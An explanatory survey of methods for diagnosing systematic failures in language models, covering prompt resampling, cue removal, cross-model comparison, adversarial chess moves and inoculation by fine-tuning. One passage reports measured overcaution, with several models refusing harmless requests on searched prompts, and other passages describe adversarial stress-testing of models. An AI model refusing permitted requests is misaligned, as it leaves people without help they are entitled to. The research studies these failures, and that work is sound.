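### Resampling and rewording the prompt

The simplest way to check a failure is to ask the same question again, because a chatbot's answer can vary between attempts. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied failures that may come from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers combine separate datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistake. The researchers worry that a model also learns accidental cues about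 when to use each behaviour.

The search tool SURF has a language model write prompts with randomly chosen features, such as being in Russian or mentioning cars. Another model scores the tested model's answer to each prompt from 0 to 100 for a particular fault, and features of the high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. A typical search has 20 rounds of 360 prompts, and 15 searches run in parallel, for a total of about 108,000 prompts. The table gives the share of the final 75 prompts that produced the fault.

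| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Ignoring the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Needless maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
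| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These rates come from prompts selected by a search for failures, so a rate of 100% does not mean that a model refuses every harmless request. To check whether the failures were luck, Murray and colleagues took the 45 worst prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 ways without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to each version. Apart from the maths fault, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced them only slightly.

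In one of these failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers then tried dozens of versions of "Is 2+5=7?", 20 times each. Haiku answered no every time to "Does 2+5 equal 7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The repeated trials rule out luck, but the researchers found no clear pattern in the wording that would predict Haiku's answer to a new version.

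The researchers had a better chance of finding the rule with Tülu 3, because its developers have published its training data. About 250 of its training prompts are questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that correct the premise. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such false denials became less common when Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these corrections, or with more examples that accept a true premise.

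Tülu 3 was also trained on examples of extracting facts from a passage, in a fixed layout that calls for very short answers. The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into that layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers shrank by 70% on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, barely changed. If the layout had simply made the questions harder, Qwen2-7B's accuracy would probably have fallen too.

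These failures also depend on the setting. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions its Claude models receive before a conversation, greatly reduced the failure rates.

### Removing the suspected cue

A cue can go with a label in the training data without the model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate the two in four steps:

1. A language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
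2. Statistical tests keep the cues that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences. A program checks that the cue has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
4. The researchers compare the classifier's output before and after the edit.

The comparison uses the change in probability

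Δp = p(y | edited example) − p(y | original example)

where y is the label that goes with the cue. If the classifier relies on the cue, Δp should on average be clearly below zero.

On MultiNLI, 625 proposed cues were narrowed to ten, of which the tests confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 points on average, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. These edits change the cue in otherwise ordinary sentences, so they provide evidence that HANS could not.

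The cue with the strongest correlation failed the test for both models. When the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis one like "never", the odds of "contradiction" are ten times higher than otherwise. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that models don't necessarily use a cue just because it has a strong correlation. They are probably right, but this cue is weak evidence. Removing it shifted the output by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two cues that passed, and it appears in only 1% of contradiction pairs, so the test may have had too few examples to reach statistical significance. The three cues that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are better evidence, since removing them shifted RoBERTa's output by less than 3 points.

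Film reviews served as a check on the method. Words such as "excellent" correlate strongly with positive labels, but they also express what the task measures, so a sound test should not flag them as shortcuts. Of the 13 cues common enough to test, the method confirmed none as shortcuts.

The edits are imperfect. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. When an example contained several cues, the editing model removed them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one cue, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

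### Comparing failures across models

When many models fail the same questions, a quirk of one model is unlikely to be the cause. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) recorded which of 18 models failed each of 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, science and programming. It kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and grouped them mainly by which models had failed them, giving only a small weight to the wording. This produced 25 groups, most of which mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

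To check whether the groups were real, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. The shuffling kept each model's overall score but removed any connection between the failures of different models. None of the shuffled versions fitted the groups as well as the real results.

The shuffling check cannot show how much of the grouping comes from missing data. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks, which left 55.2% of the entries missing, and Saban filled each gap with that model's average. Each of the twelve models therefore has the same value for every task in those benchmarks, which makes the tasks look alike whether or not the models fail on them for the same reason. Shuffling breaks up this artificial similarity along with any real similarity.

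Predicting the failures of a new model is a better test. Saban rebuilt the groups without one model, then used the most similar remaining model to predict which groups would be difficult for the excluded model. The average score was 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. A related method that used five similar models had scores ranging from 0.51 for Yi-34B, an older open model, to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini.

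Shared failure can also come from a faulty test, because a wrong answer key would make every good model fail. In a separate set of attacks on AI agents, the systematic failure was in the scoring. Saban found that the language model judging whether an attack had worked differed from the recorded network activity by 73 to 100 percentage points.

### Forcing an illegal chess move

Chess removes any doubt about the right answer, since the rules determine which moves are legal. Some researchers have argued that language models trained only on written records of games learn an internal model of the board and its rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), the test of that claim is soundness. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves s, and m(s) is the move that the model chooses, the model is sound when

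m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which a legal move exists.

One illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound. To find such moves, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small models on different collections of chess games and played White against them. Their strongest adversary always plays the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

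On ordinary test games, models trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against the adversary, a model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 39%, but that rose to 86.4% when play began after 60 random legal moves. Random play from the same positions led to an illegal move in 49.5% of games, so unfamiliar positions account for much of the failure rate and the adversary for the rest.

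A single counterexample shows that a model is unsound, but not that its failures follow a rule. When Balogh and Jelasity had the models choose at random among their four most likely options, instead of always taking the top one, the attack still worked. They take this to mean that the attack finds whole regions of positions that the models handle badly. They also found a rule that anyone can check: many of the models suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data.

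Researchers trained probes to recover the position of the pieces from the models' internal activity. In one attack on the models trained on the largest collections, more than 80% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered. The models seem to have encoded enough about the board to rule out those moves, but not to have used that information when choosing them.

### One architecture, a hundred training runs

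A failure that passes these tests may still be specific to one trained copy of a model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained parameters and used the same examples, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final classifier.

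All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong label. The range was even wider for some kinds of sentence.

| HANS pairs where the shortcut is wrong | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
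| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "The senators paid in the office danced" / "The senators paid in the office" | 0% | 2% | 0% |

In the original HANS study, BERT scored 0% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, but this came from a single run, and another run of the same training procedure could have scored 66%. Chance variation in the test items cannot explain such a spread. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 17 points on the swapped pairs.

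Ordinary test scores vary far less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning the same size of BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. The standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points, and the paper estimates that it would be 0.21 with unlimited test examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen prefer the explanation that many parameter settings fit MultiNLI about equally well. Some use word order and others rely on overlap, and the training data contain too few counterexamples to favour either. In their account, small accidents of training then determine which setting a run reaches. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that runs that did well on overlap pairs and runs that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions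 of good parameter settings with worse settings between them.

A failure on swapped subjects and objects can therefore come from one training run rather than from BERT's architecture, because other runs with that architecture largely avoid it. However, no run got more than 4% of the passive sentences right. All 100 runs also shared their pretrained parameters, training data and fine-tuning method, and any of these could be responsible. Showing that the architecture is responsible would require runs that vary those factors too, or an argument from the design itself, like the one about Decomposable Attention and word order.

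A few training runs can easily miss the runs that avoid a failure. If a fraction q of runs avoid it, the chance that k independent runs all show it is (1 − q)ᵏ. Ravuru and Srivastava used three runs. If q is 10%, three runs would all fail 73% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to bring that chance below 10%. Retraining a large commercial model from scratch even three times is rarely practical, so outsiders who find a systematic failure in one usually cannot tell whether another run would have had it.

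## Inoculation by fine-tuning

Inoculation by fine-tuning helps find the cause of a large model's failure with much less compute than retraining from scratch. A researcher fine-tunes the model on a few challenge examples with their correct labels, then tests it again on both the challenge dataset and the original one. A failure that fine-tuning fixes suggests a different cause from one that persists. Liu and colleagues took the name from medicine, comparing the challenge examples to a small dose of a pathogen.

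Inoculation by fine-tuning distinguishes blind spots in the training data from weaknesses shared by a whole family of models. It has no separate category for an ability that a model has but does not use.

### The procedure

1. Train the model on the original training set and measure its performance gap.
2. Divide the challenge dataset into a small training part and a test part.
3. Draw 1,000 examples at random from the training part, then draw smaller samples from within that one. The 5 examples in a small sample are also among the 100 in a larger one, and those 100 are among the 1,000.
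4. For each sample size, fine-tune the trained model on the sample. After each pass through the sample, check accuracy on the original development set, and stop once it has gone five passes without improving.
5. Test the fine-tuned model on both test sets.

Because the samples are nested, the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune one model include the 100 used for another. A difference between the two models' scores therefore can't come from using entirely different samples. Nesting doesn't help if the first 100 examples happen to be unrepresentative, since every larger sample contains them.

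The stopping rule uses the original development set to avoid using challenge examples beyond the stated dose and to check that the model has not completely forgotten its original task. As a side effect, training can end early. If fine-tuning lowers the original score from the start, the model gets only about five passes, which would be 20 parameter updates for 100 examples in batches of 32.

One setting does depend on the challenge data: the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. For each sample size, Liu and colleagues tried several rates and reported the best challenge score. This favours recovery, because it selects a rate that repairs the failure but harms the original task over one that does slightly less of both.

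### Measuring recovery and damage

Two figures summarise the result. Let O(n) be accuracy on the original test set after fine-tuning on n challenge examples, and C(n) accuracy on the challenge test set. The share of the gap closed is

R(n) = [C(n) − C(0)] / [O(0) − C(0)]

and the damage is

D(n) = O(0) − O(n)

A model might start with 85% on the original test and 60% on the challenge test, a gap of 25 points. If fine-tuning leaves it at 84.5% and 83%, R is 23/25, or 92%, and D is 0.5 points. If it ends at 76% and 85% instead, R is 100% and D is 9 points, so it has recovered completely on the challenge test but lost considerable accuracy on the original test.

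The denominator of R is the gap before fine-tuning, which matters when the original score falls. If the original score fell to 60% while the challenge score stayed at 60%, the gap might seem to have closed because the two scores would be equal. R would correctly be zero, and damage would be 25 points.

Liu and colleagues describe three outcomes, which the two figures express as follows.

| Outcome | R | D | Their reading |
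|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near 100% | Near zero | The original data lacked variety, and the model family can handle the challenge |
| 2 | Near zero | Near zero | The model has a fundamental weakness and cannot adapt even after some exposure |
| 3 | Any value | Clearly above zero | The challenge data conflict with the original data, perhaps through different proportions of labels or a cue found in only one of them |

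They set no numerical thresholds and warn that a result can fall between the three.

Recovery speed is how quickly R rises as n grows, but researchers can also follow recovery over training steps. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) does this on HANS, the dataset of word-overlap traps, but uses inoculation as a convenient way to produce models with different levels of skill. It starts from a large version of RoBERTa already trained on MultiNLI.

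| Training steps on HANS | Accuracy on subsequence pairs | Accuracy on constituent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| 75 | 87.1% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

On the constituent pairs, accuracy rose by 12 points in the first 75 steps and by 27 points in the next 25. Stopping at 75 steps would have made the weakness look fairly persistent. The learning rate was set to increase over the first 500 steps, so it was still rising when each run ended, which probably explains some of the late acceleration.

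### Results on six challenge datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention models trained on MultiNLI. They also tested it on Adversarial SQuAD, using the reading systems BiDAF and QANet and distractor sentences that do not depend on the model under test.

| Challenge dataset | Share of the gap closed | Effect on the original score | Outcome |
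|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Over 90% with 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high | 1 |
| Negation | Over 90% with 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high | 1 |
| Spelling errors | No substantial share | Unchanged | 2 |
| Length mismatch | No substantial share | Unchanged | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | All, with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (Decomposable Attention) | Falls substantially | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Over 60% with 400 examples (BiDAF) | Falls by 7% | 3 |

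The two models in each experiment followed similar trends. The inference results also held when the researchers used MultiNLI's mismatched development set, instead of the matched one, to decide when to stop.

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that the word-overlap and negation tests probably exploit easily filled gaps in the training data rather than show that the models cannot capture meaning. This is a reasonable explanation of the failures, but a model could pass either test by learning to ignore one fixed phrase.

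One possible explanation for the spelling result is that ESIM represents whole words, so it might have no useful representation of a misspelling such as "ordets", and fine-tuning on a few examples would not supply one. To test this, the researchers built a version of ESIM that also reads each word letter by letter, but it recovered no better. They infer that the weakness goes beyond how ESIM represents words, but they did not identify its source.

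The length-mismatch result is weaker evidence. The best model in the original stress-test study lost 26 points on this test, but ESIM lost only 2.5. When the gap is that small, a one-point change in accuracy moves R by 40 percentage points. The gap stayed the same after fine-tuning, so ESIM was not adapting, but a loss of 2.5 points is hardly a fundamental weakness.

### Three rules that pass a numerical reasoning test

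Naik and colleagues had concluded from the numerical test that models could not reason with numbers. Complete recovery after 100 examples seems to contradict them, unless a network can learn arithmetic from a hundred sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues thought this unlikely and looked for an easier way to pass. They found three rules, which apply in order:

| Rule | Pairs it covers | Pairs it labels correctly |
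|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise contains either phrase, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All three together | 7,596 | 6,233 (82%) |

None of the rules involves a number. In one example, Tim has 350 pounds of cement in the premise and less than 750 pounds in the hypothesis. The second rule assigns the label "neutral" without comparing 350 with 750. The three labels are equally common in the test, so guessing would score only 33%.

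The same rules can explain the damage. Most ordinary sentence pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that applied the first rule everywhere would label most of MultiNLI "contradiction" and get about two thirds of it wrong. A real model would presumably learn something less crude, but any shift toward that rule would lower its original score. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model recovers quickly on a test but loses much of its original accuracy, the test probably covers one narrow aspect of a phenomenon. Naik and colleagues may still have been right that the models could not handle numbers, since neither the failure nor the recovery showed whether they could.

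### A distractor that always comes last

Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. Its distracting sentence always comes last, and Jia and Liang had already shown that models trained on such paragraphs learn to ignore the last sentence. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF probably did the same. In ordinary SQuAD paragraphs the last sentence sometimes contains the answer, so ignoring it would explain the 7% loss in BiDAF's original score as well as the 60% recovery.

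Skewed labels can produce this pattern too. Every pair in the antonymy test is a contradiction, so fine-tuning can teach a model to answer "contradiction" to everything. Such a model would score 100% on the test and about 33% on MultiNLI. For the best model in the original stress-test study, which started at 74.2% on MultiNLI and 15.1% on the antonymy test, R would be 144% and D about 41 points. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded antonymy from their main analysis and said that the method needs challenge data with reasonably balanced labels. They added that such imbalance is a sign that the test covers little of the phenomenon.

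### Lossless inoculation

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, changed how to choose among fine-tuned models. For each number of examples k, from 50 to 3,000, they fine-tuned several versions of a model with different learning rates, numbers of training passes and, for BERT, random starting points. They then kept the version M with the highest value of

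½ [S_frag(M) + S_orig(M)]

where S_frag is its score on the challenge dataset and S_orig its score on the original one. They call this lossless inoculation, although it only discourages losses and does not rule them out.

The rule for selecting a model can change the diagnosis. Suppose the two worked cases above came from the same model at two learning rates, one ending at 84.5% original and 83% challenge accuracy, the other at 76% and 85%. Liu and colleagues select by challenge accuracy, so they would choose the second and report Outcome 3. Richardson and colleagues select by the average of the two scores, so they would choose the first, which averages 83.75% against 80.5%, and report Outcome 1. Some of the damage in an Outcome 3 may therefore come from the selection rule, and a careful researcher would look at several learning rates before blaming a conflict between the datasets. Averaging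 also gives a point lost on the original task the same weight as a point gained on the challenge. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of maximising the challenge score among versions that lose little on the original task.

They tested their rule on eight challenge datasets generated from formal rules. Six cover elementary logic: negation, "and", quantifiers such as "everyone", counting, conditionals and comparatives. In a typical counting example, the premise lists the people Nellie has visited, and the hypothesis is that she has visited more than 10. The other two, one simple and one hard, test monotonicity, which concerns when a more general or more specific word can replace another. For example, "all dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced" but not "all mammals danced". In the logic datasets, the names of people and places in the test examples never appear in the training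 examples.

| Model | Six logic datasets, before → after | Two monotonicity datasets, before → after | MultiNLI accuracy after | Loss on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% → 98.0% | 62.8% → 97.8% | 83.7% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM | 44.3% → 86.4% | 62.8% → 96.5% | 72.0% | 5.9 points |
| Decomposable Attention | 42.1% → 71.7% | 48.4% → 93.5% | 66.1% | 6.7 points |

The "before" scores of ESIM and Decomposable Attention come from versions trained on SNLI, and the "after" scores from versions trained on MultiNLI, so an exact R would be misleading. Even so, the results broadly and clearly show that BERT mastered nearly everything with little loss of accuracy on its original task, while the two older models learned less and had larger losses.

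Simple cues are a less likely explanation here than in the numerical test. A small network trained on the logic datasets averaged 49.3% when given only the hypothesis and 52.0% when given both sentences. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.6%, so the hypotheses do contain some information about the label, but far too little to explain BERT's 98%.

Comparatives are a useful check on the method because one of the models, Decomposable Attention, ignores word order, which is an independent reason to expect it to fail on them. If John is taller than both Gordon and Erik, it doesn't follow that Erik is taller than Gordon, and getting such cases right depends on who comes before "taller than" and who comes after. Decomposable Attention never mastered the comparatives, and Richardson and colleagues attribute this to its architecture. In this case, at least, the model that failed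 to recover did lack the ability being tested.

BERT's small loss depended on finding suitable settings. Richardson and colleagues report that versions with less suitable settings were often prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out what a model had learned before. A large D can therefore result from too limited a search for good settings.

### Partial recovery on tables

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to inference from tables of facts taken from Wikipedia, and the result was less clear-cut. One table gives the length of the album *Breakfast in America* as 46:06, which entails the hypothesis that the album is 46 minutes long. The model, a large RoBERTa, received each row of the table as a sentence.

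One challenge dataset changes the hypothesis, for example from 46 minutes to 56, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. A second changes the table, for example by giving the album the 125-minute running time of the film *Bridesmaids*. A model that relies on facts remembered from its earlier training instead of the table will get some of these wrong. Both datasets include edits that keep the correct label and edits that reverse it, and the model did much worse on the reversals.

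Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 and 300 examples of each kind. The table shows R for the reversed labels, calculated from their accuracy figures, and D on the full original test set.

| Challenge dataset | Accuracy on reversed labels: before, after 100, after 300 | R after 100 and 300 | D after 100 and 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited hypotheses | 51.5%, 57.9%, 57.5% | 37%, 34% | 7.4 and 7.6 points |
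| Edited tables | 44.0%, 50.4%, 52.1% | 23%, 29% | 5.2 and 7.5 points |

They classify both results as Outcome 3 and call the experiment a partial success. Tripling the dose hardly helped, and at least two thirds of the gap remained, so the results are nearly as close to Outcome 2 as to Outcome 3.

The gains also depended on where the test examples came from. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, accuracy on label-reversing edits rose by 25 points when the edited hypotheses came from the model's own training data, four times the gain when they came from the test set. Testing only on edited training hypotheses would have greatly overstated the repair's success.

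Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the damage occurs because the model exploits cues in the original data that fail in the challenge data, and vice versa. For the edited hypotheses, skewed labels may be a simpler explanation. The researchers avoided editing neutral pairs, so the fine-tuning examples were presumably all entailments and contradictions. After 100 examples, accuracy fell by 7.4 points on the full test set but by only 0.9 points on original pairs with those two labels. Most of the loss therefore seems to be on neutral pairs, which would fit a model that had learned to avoid the neutral label. Skewed labels don't explain the result for the edited tables, where accuracy on original entailments and contradictions fell by 5.9 points.

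### Damage outside the original test set

D measures only damage that shows up on the original test set. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a different kind of damage in TransFuser, a driving model. Fine-tuning repaired the targeted type of failure, but after training on 1,000 camera frames, the model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as it had before, and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. Both reactions were still above their starting level after 20,000 frames. A standard remedy for this side effect, which trains the last layer before the rest of the network, made the increase at 1,000 frames even larger.

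A second driving model, ReCogDrive, became less sensitive to such changes after fine-tuning, partly because it relied less on the image. Lower sensitivity is therefore not always an improvement, so *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* recommends monitoring how much a model uses the image as well as how strongly it reacts to changes.

### Inoculating large language models

Liu and colleagues noted that fine-tuning is only one way to inoculate a model. Since fine-tuning a large language model on several challenge datasets is costly, *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) inoculates the model through the prompt instead. The prompt describes the task and every type of alteration, then gives worked examples from the original dataset and each challenge dataset. For comparison, other prompts contain only the task description, or the description with original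 examples. The model's parameters never change, so any recovery shows what the existing model can do with help from the prompt, and any damage to its performance disappears when the prompt is removed.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used fine-tuning to investigate why language models fail to correct their own mistakes. The cause could be a missing ability or an unused one. To separate the two, Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to give the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is

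1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when a trivial error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, was in the user's message, and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning before they answer and three datasets ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

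Tsui suspected that post-training data caused the blind spot. In several common collections for models of this kind, the median example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" that signals a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of those examples were not mathematical, so the model could hardly have learned the mathematics in the tests from them.

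This looks like both a data blind spot and an unused ability. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, which supports that reading. For this failure, the prompt is better evidence of an unused ability than the fine-tuning is, because with the prompt the ability could not have come from new training data.

The 76% figure may be misleading because the blind spot is a ratio, which can shrink without any improvement in self-correction. A model that corrects 30% of its own errors and 90% of the user's has a blind spot of 67%. If it corrected only 60% of the user's errors and still 30% of its own, the blind spot would shrink to 50%. Accuracy on the user's errors did fall on two of the three datasets after fine-tuning, so separate figures for recovery and damage would be more informative.

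Tsui planted the errors in these tests, and models find their own errors harder to correct. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made unprompted, but presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models evidently knew enough to correct that small share, but either explanation remains possible for the rest.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a different technique with a similar name. The technique adds to the training data an instruction that elicits an unwanted trait, so that the model shows less of the trait when the instruction is absent.

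### From recovery to diagnosis

The inference from a recovery curve to the cause of a failure depends on four premises:

1. The test is sound, meaning that its labels are correct and its difficulty comes from the phenomenon it names.
2. A small dose of examples cannot teach an ability that the model lacks.
3. Gains on held-out challenge items show command of the phenomenon.
4. An ability that is available to the model would surface after a small dose.

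If a model recovers after 100 examples of negation, it can now handle negation, by the third premise. It cannot have acquired that ability from 100 examples, by the second premise, so it already had the ability and the original training had not brought it out. If the model does not recover, it lacked the ability, because the fourth premise holds that an available ability would have appeared. Both arguments need the first premise, since a faulty test can cause failure or recovery for reasons unrelated to negation.

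Liu and colleagues themselves rejected the third premise for the numerical test, where a model can improve on held-out items without comparing any numbers. Relying on the fourth premise would have misled anyone who stopped training RoBERTa on the constituent pairs after 75 steps.

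## What the speed of recovery measures

Two of the four premises are about speed. One is that a small amount of training cannot teach a model an ability it lacks, and the other is that an ability it already has would appear quickly. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how a diagnosis based on these premises can be wrong.

### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier computes

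score = a_s·w_s·s + a_t·w_t·t

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Here s is a shortcut and t is the true feature, and each is either +1 or −1. The correct label always equals t. In the original data s equals t too, so the shortcut works perfectly. Training adjusts the weights w_s and w_t but not a_s and a_t, which set how strongly each feature registers in the classifier. If a_t is 0, the classifier cannot detect t at all, and the ability is missing. Let a_s be 1, and suppose the original training ended with w_s = 2 and w_t = 0, so that the classifier relies entirely on the shortcut.

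A counterexample has s = 1, t = −1 and the label −1. The classifier gives it a score of 2 and gets it wrong. Fine-tuning on counterexamples with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−label × score)), lowers w_s and raises w_t, each in proportion to the strength of its feature. Let δ be the accumulated update, which is the sum over all steps of the learning rate times the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. Then

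w_s = 2 − δ and w_t = a_t·δ

The score on a counterexample is therefore 2 − (1 + a_t²)·δ, and the score on an original example with s = t = 1 is 2 − (1 − a_t²)·δ. The classifier has recovered once the first score drops below zero, but it performs worse on its original task if the second score does.

| Strength of the true feature | Counterexamples are right when | Original examples are right when |
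|---|---|---|
| a_t = 1 | δ is above 1 | always |
| a_t = 0.1 | δ is above about 1.98 | δ is below about 2.02 |
| a_t = 0 | δ is above 2 | δ is below 2 |

With a_t = 1, the classifier recovers without damage. With a_t = 0, it also "recovers", but only by reversing the shortcut, which makes every original answer wrong. With a_t = 0.1, the ability is present but weak, and the result looks the same as when the ability is missing unless training stops within a very narrow window.

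All these counterexamples have the same label. Suppose a researcher balances them with an equal number of examples where s = 1, t = 1 and the label is +1. If a_t is 0, the classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds. Its shortcut weight shrinks towards zero without crossing it, so it keeps predicting +1 for both and stays at 50% accuracy, while its original predictions remain correct. The same missing ability can therefore produce two of the three outcomes of inoculation, depending only on the labels in the challenge data.

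The speed of recovery is weak evidence of its cause. At a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier with a_t = 1 gets the same-label counterexamples right after about 14 steps, and the classifier with a_t = 0 does so after about 28. Doubling the learning rate for the second classifier removes the difference. Balanced labels prevent this false recovery, but a faint ability can then be missed. The classifier with a_t = 0.1 reaches full accuracy without damage, but it needs about five times as much training as the one with a_t = 1, so a researcher who stopped early would conclude that it lacked the ability.

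The example is too simple in one respect, because its feature strengths never change. A real network can learn to detect something new during fine-tuning, so a small dose can also produce recovery that way.

### Extractability

Researchers call the real counterpart of a_t availability or extractability. It is harder to define than a feature's predictivity, which is the share of examples in which the feature matches the label. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of a "simple", and hence readily available, feature. In earlier image experiments described in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), models given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that was easier to decode before training began. Some preferred a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was simpler.

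Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, turned extractability into a number and used it to predict how many counterexamples a model would need. Their measure is the description length of a feature:

1. Label a set of examples by whether the feature is present, and divide them into blocks of increasing size.
2. Train a classifier on the blocks so far.
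3. Use its probabilities to encode the labels of the next block, counting bits as for the excess description length.
4. Repeat to the end and add up the bits.

If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier becomes accurate after the first few blocks and the total description length stays low. As *What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out, with small blocks the total also reflects how quickly a learner finds a regularity. Extractability is therefore a kind of learning speed, measured separately for each feature. Lovering and colleagues' main quantity is the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where MDL is the description length, s is the shortcut and t is the true feature. A high ratio means the true feature is easy to extract compared with the shortcut.

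The first experiment used a small network that read sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1, its description length was 290 bits, against 360 for the shortcut, and the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of its training data. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the description length was 397,640 bits, and the network kept failing even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut. Sending the 200,000 labels at one bit each would have taken only 200,000 bits, so the classifier must have done very badly on many of the blocks. This case may be closer to a missing ability than to one that is hard to extract.

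The test with pretrained language models is more informative. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned the models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. In one pair, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" satisfies both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" produces a counterexample, which breaks the rule but still satisfies the shortcut. For each pair, they raised the share of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data in steps from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99.

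| Model | Rank correlation between relative extractability and the share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GloVe vectors with a small network | −0.58 |
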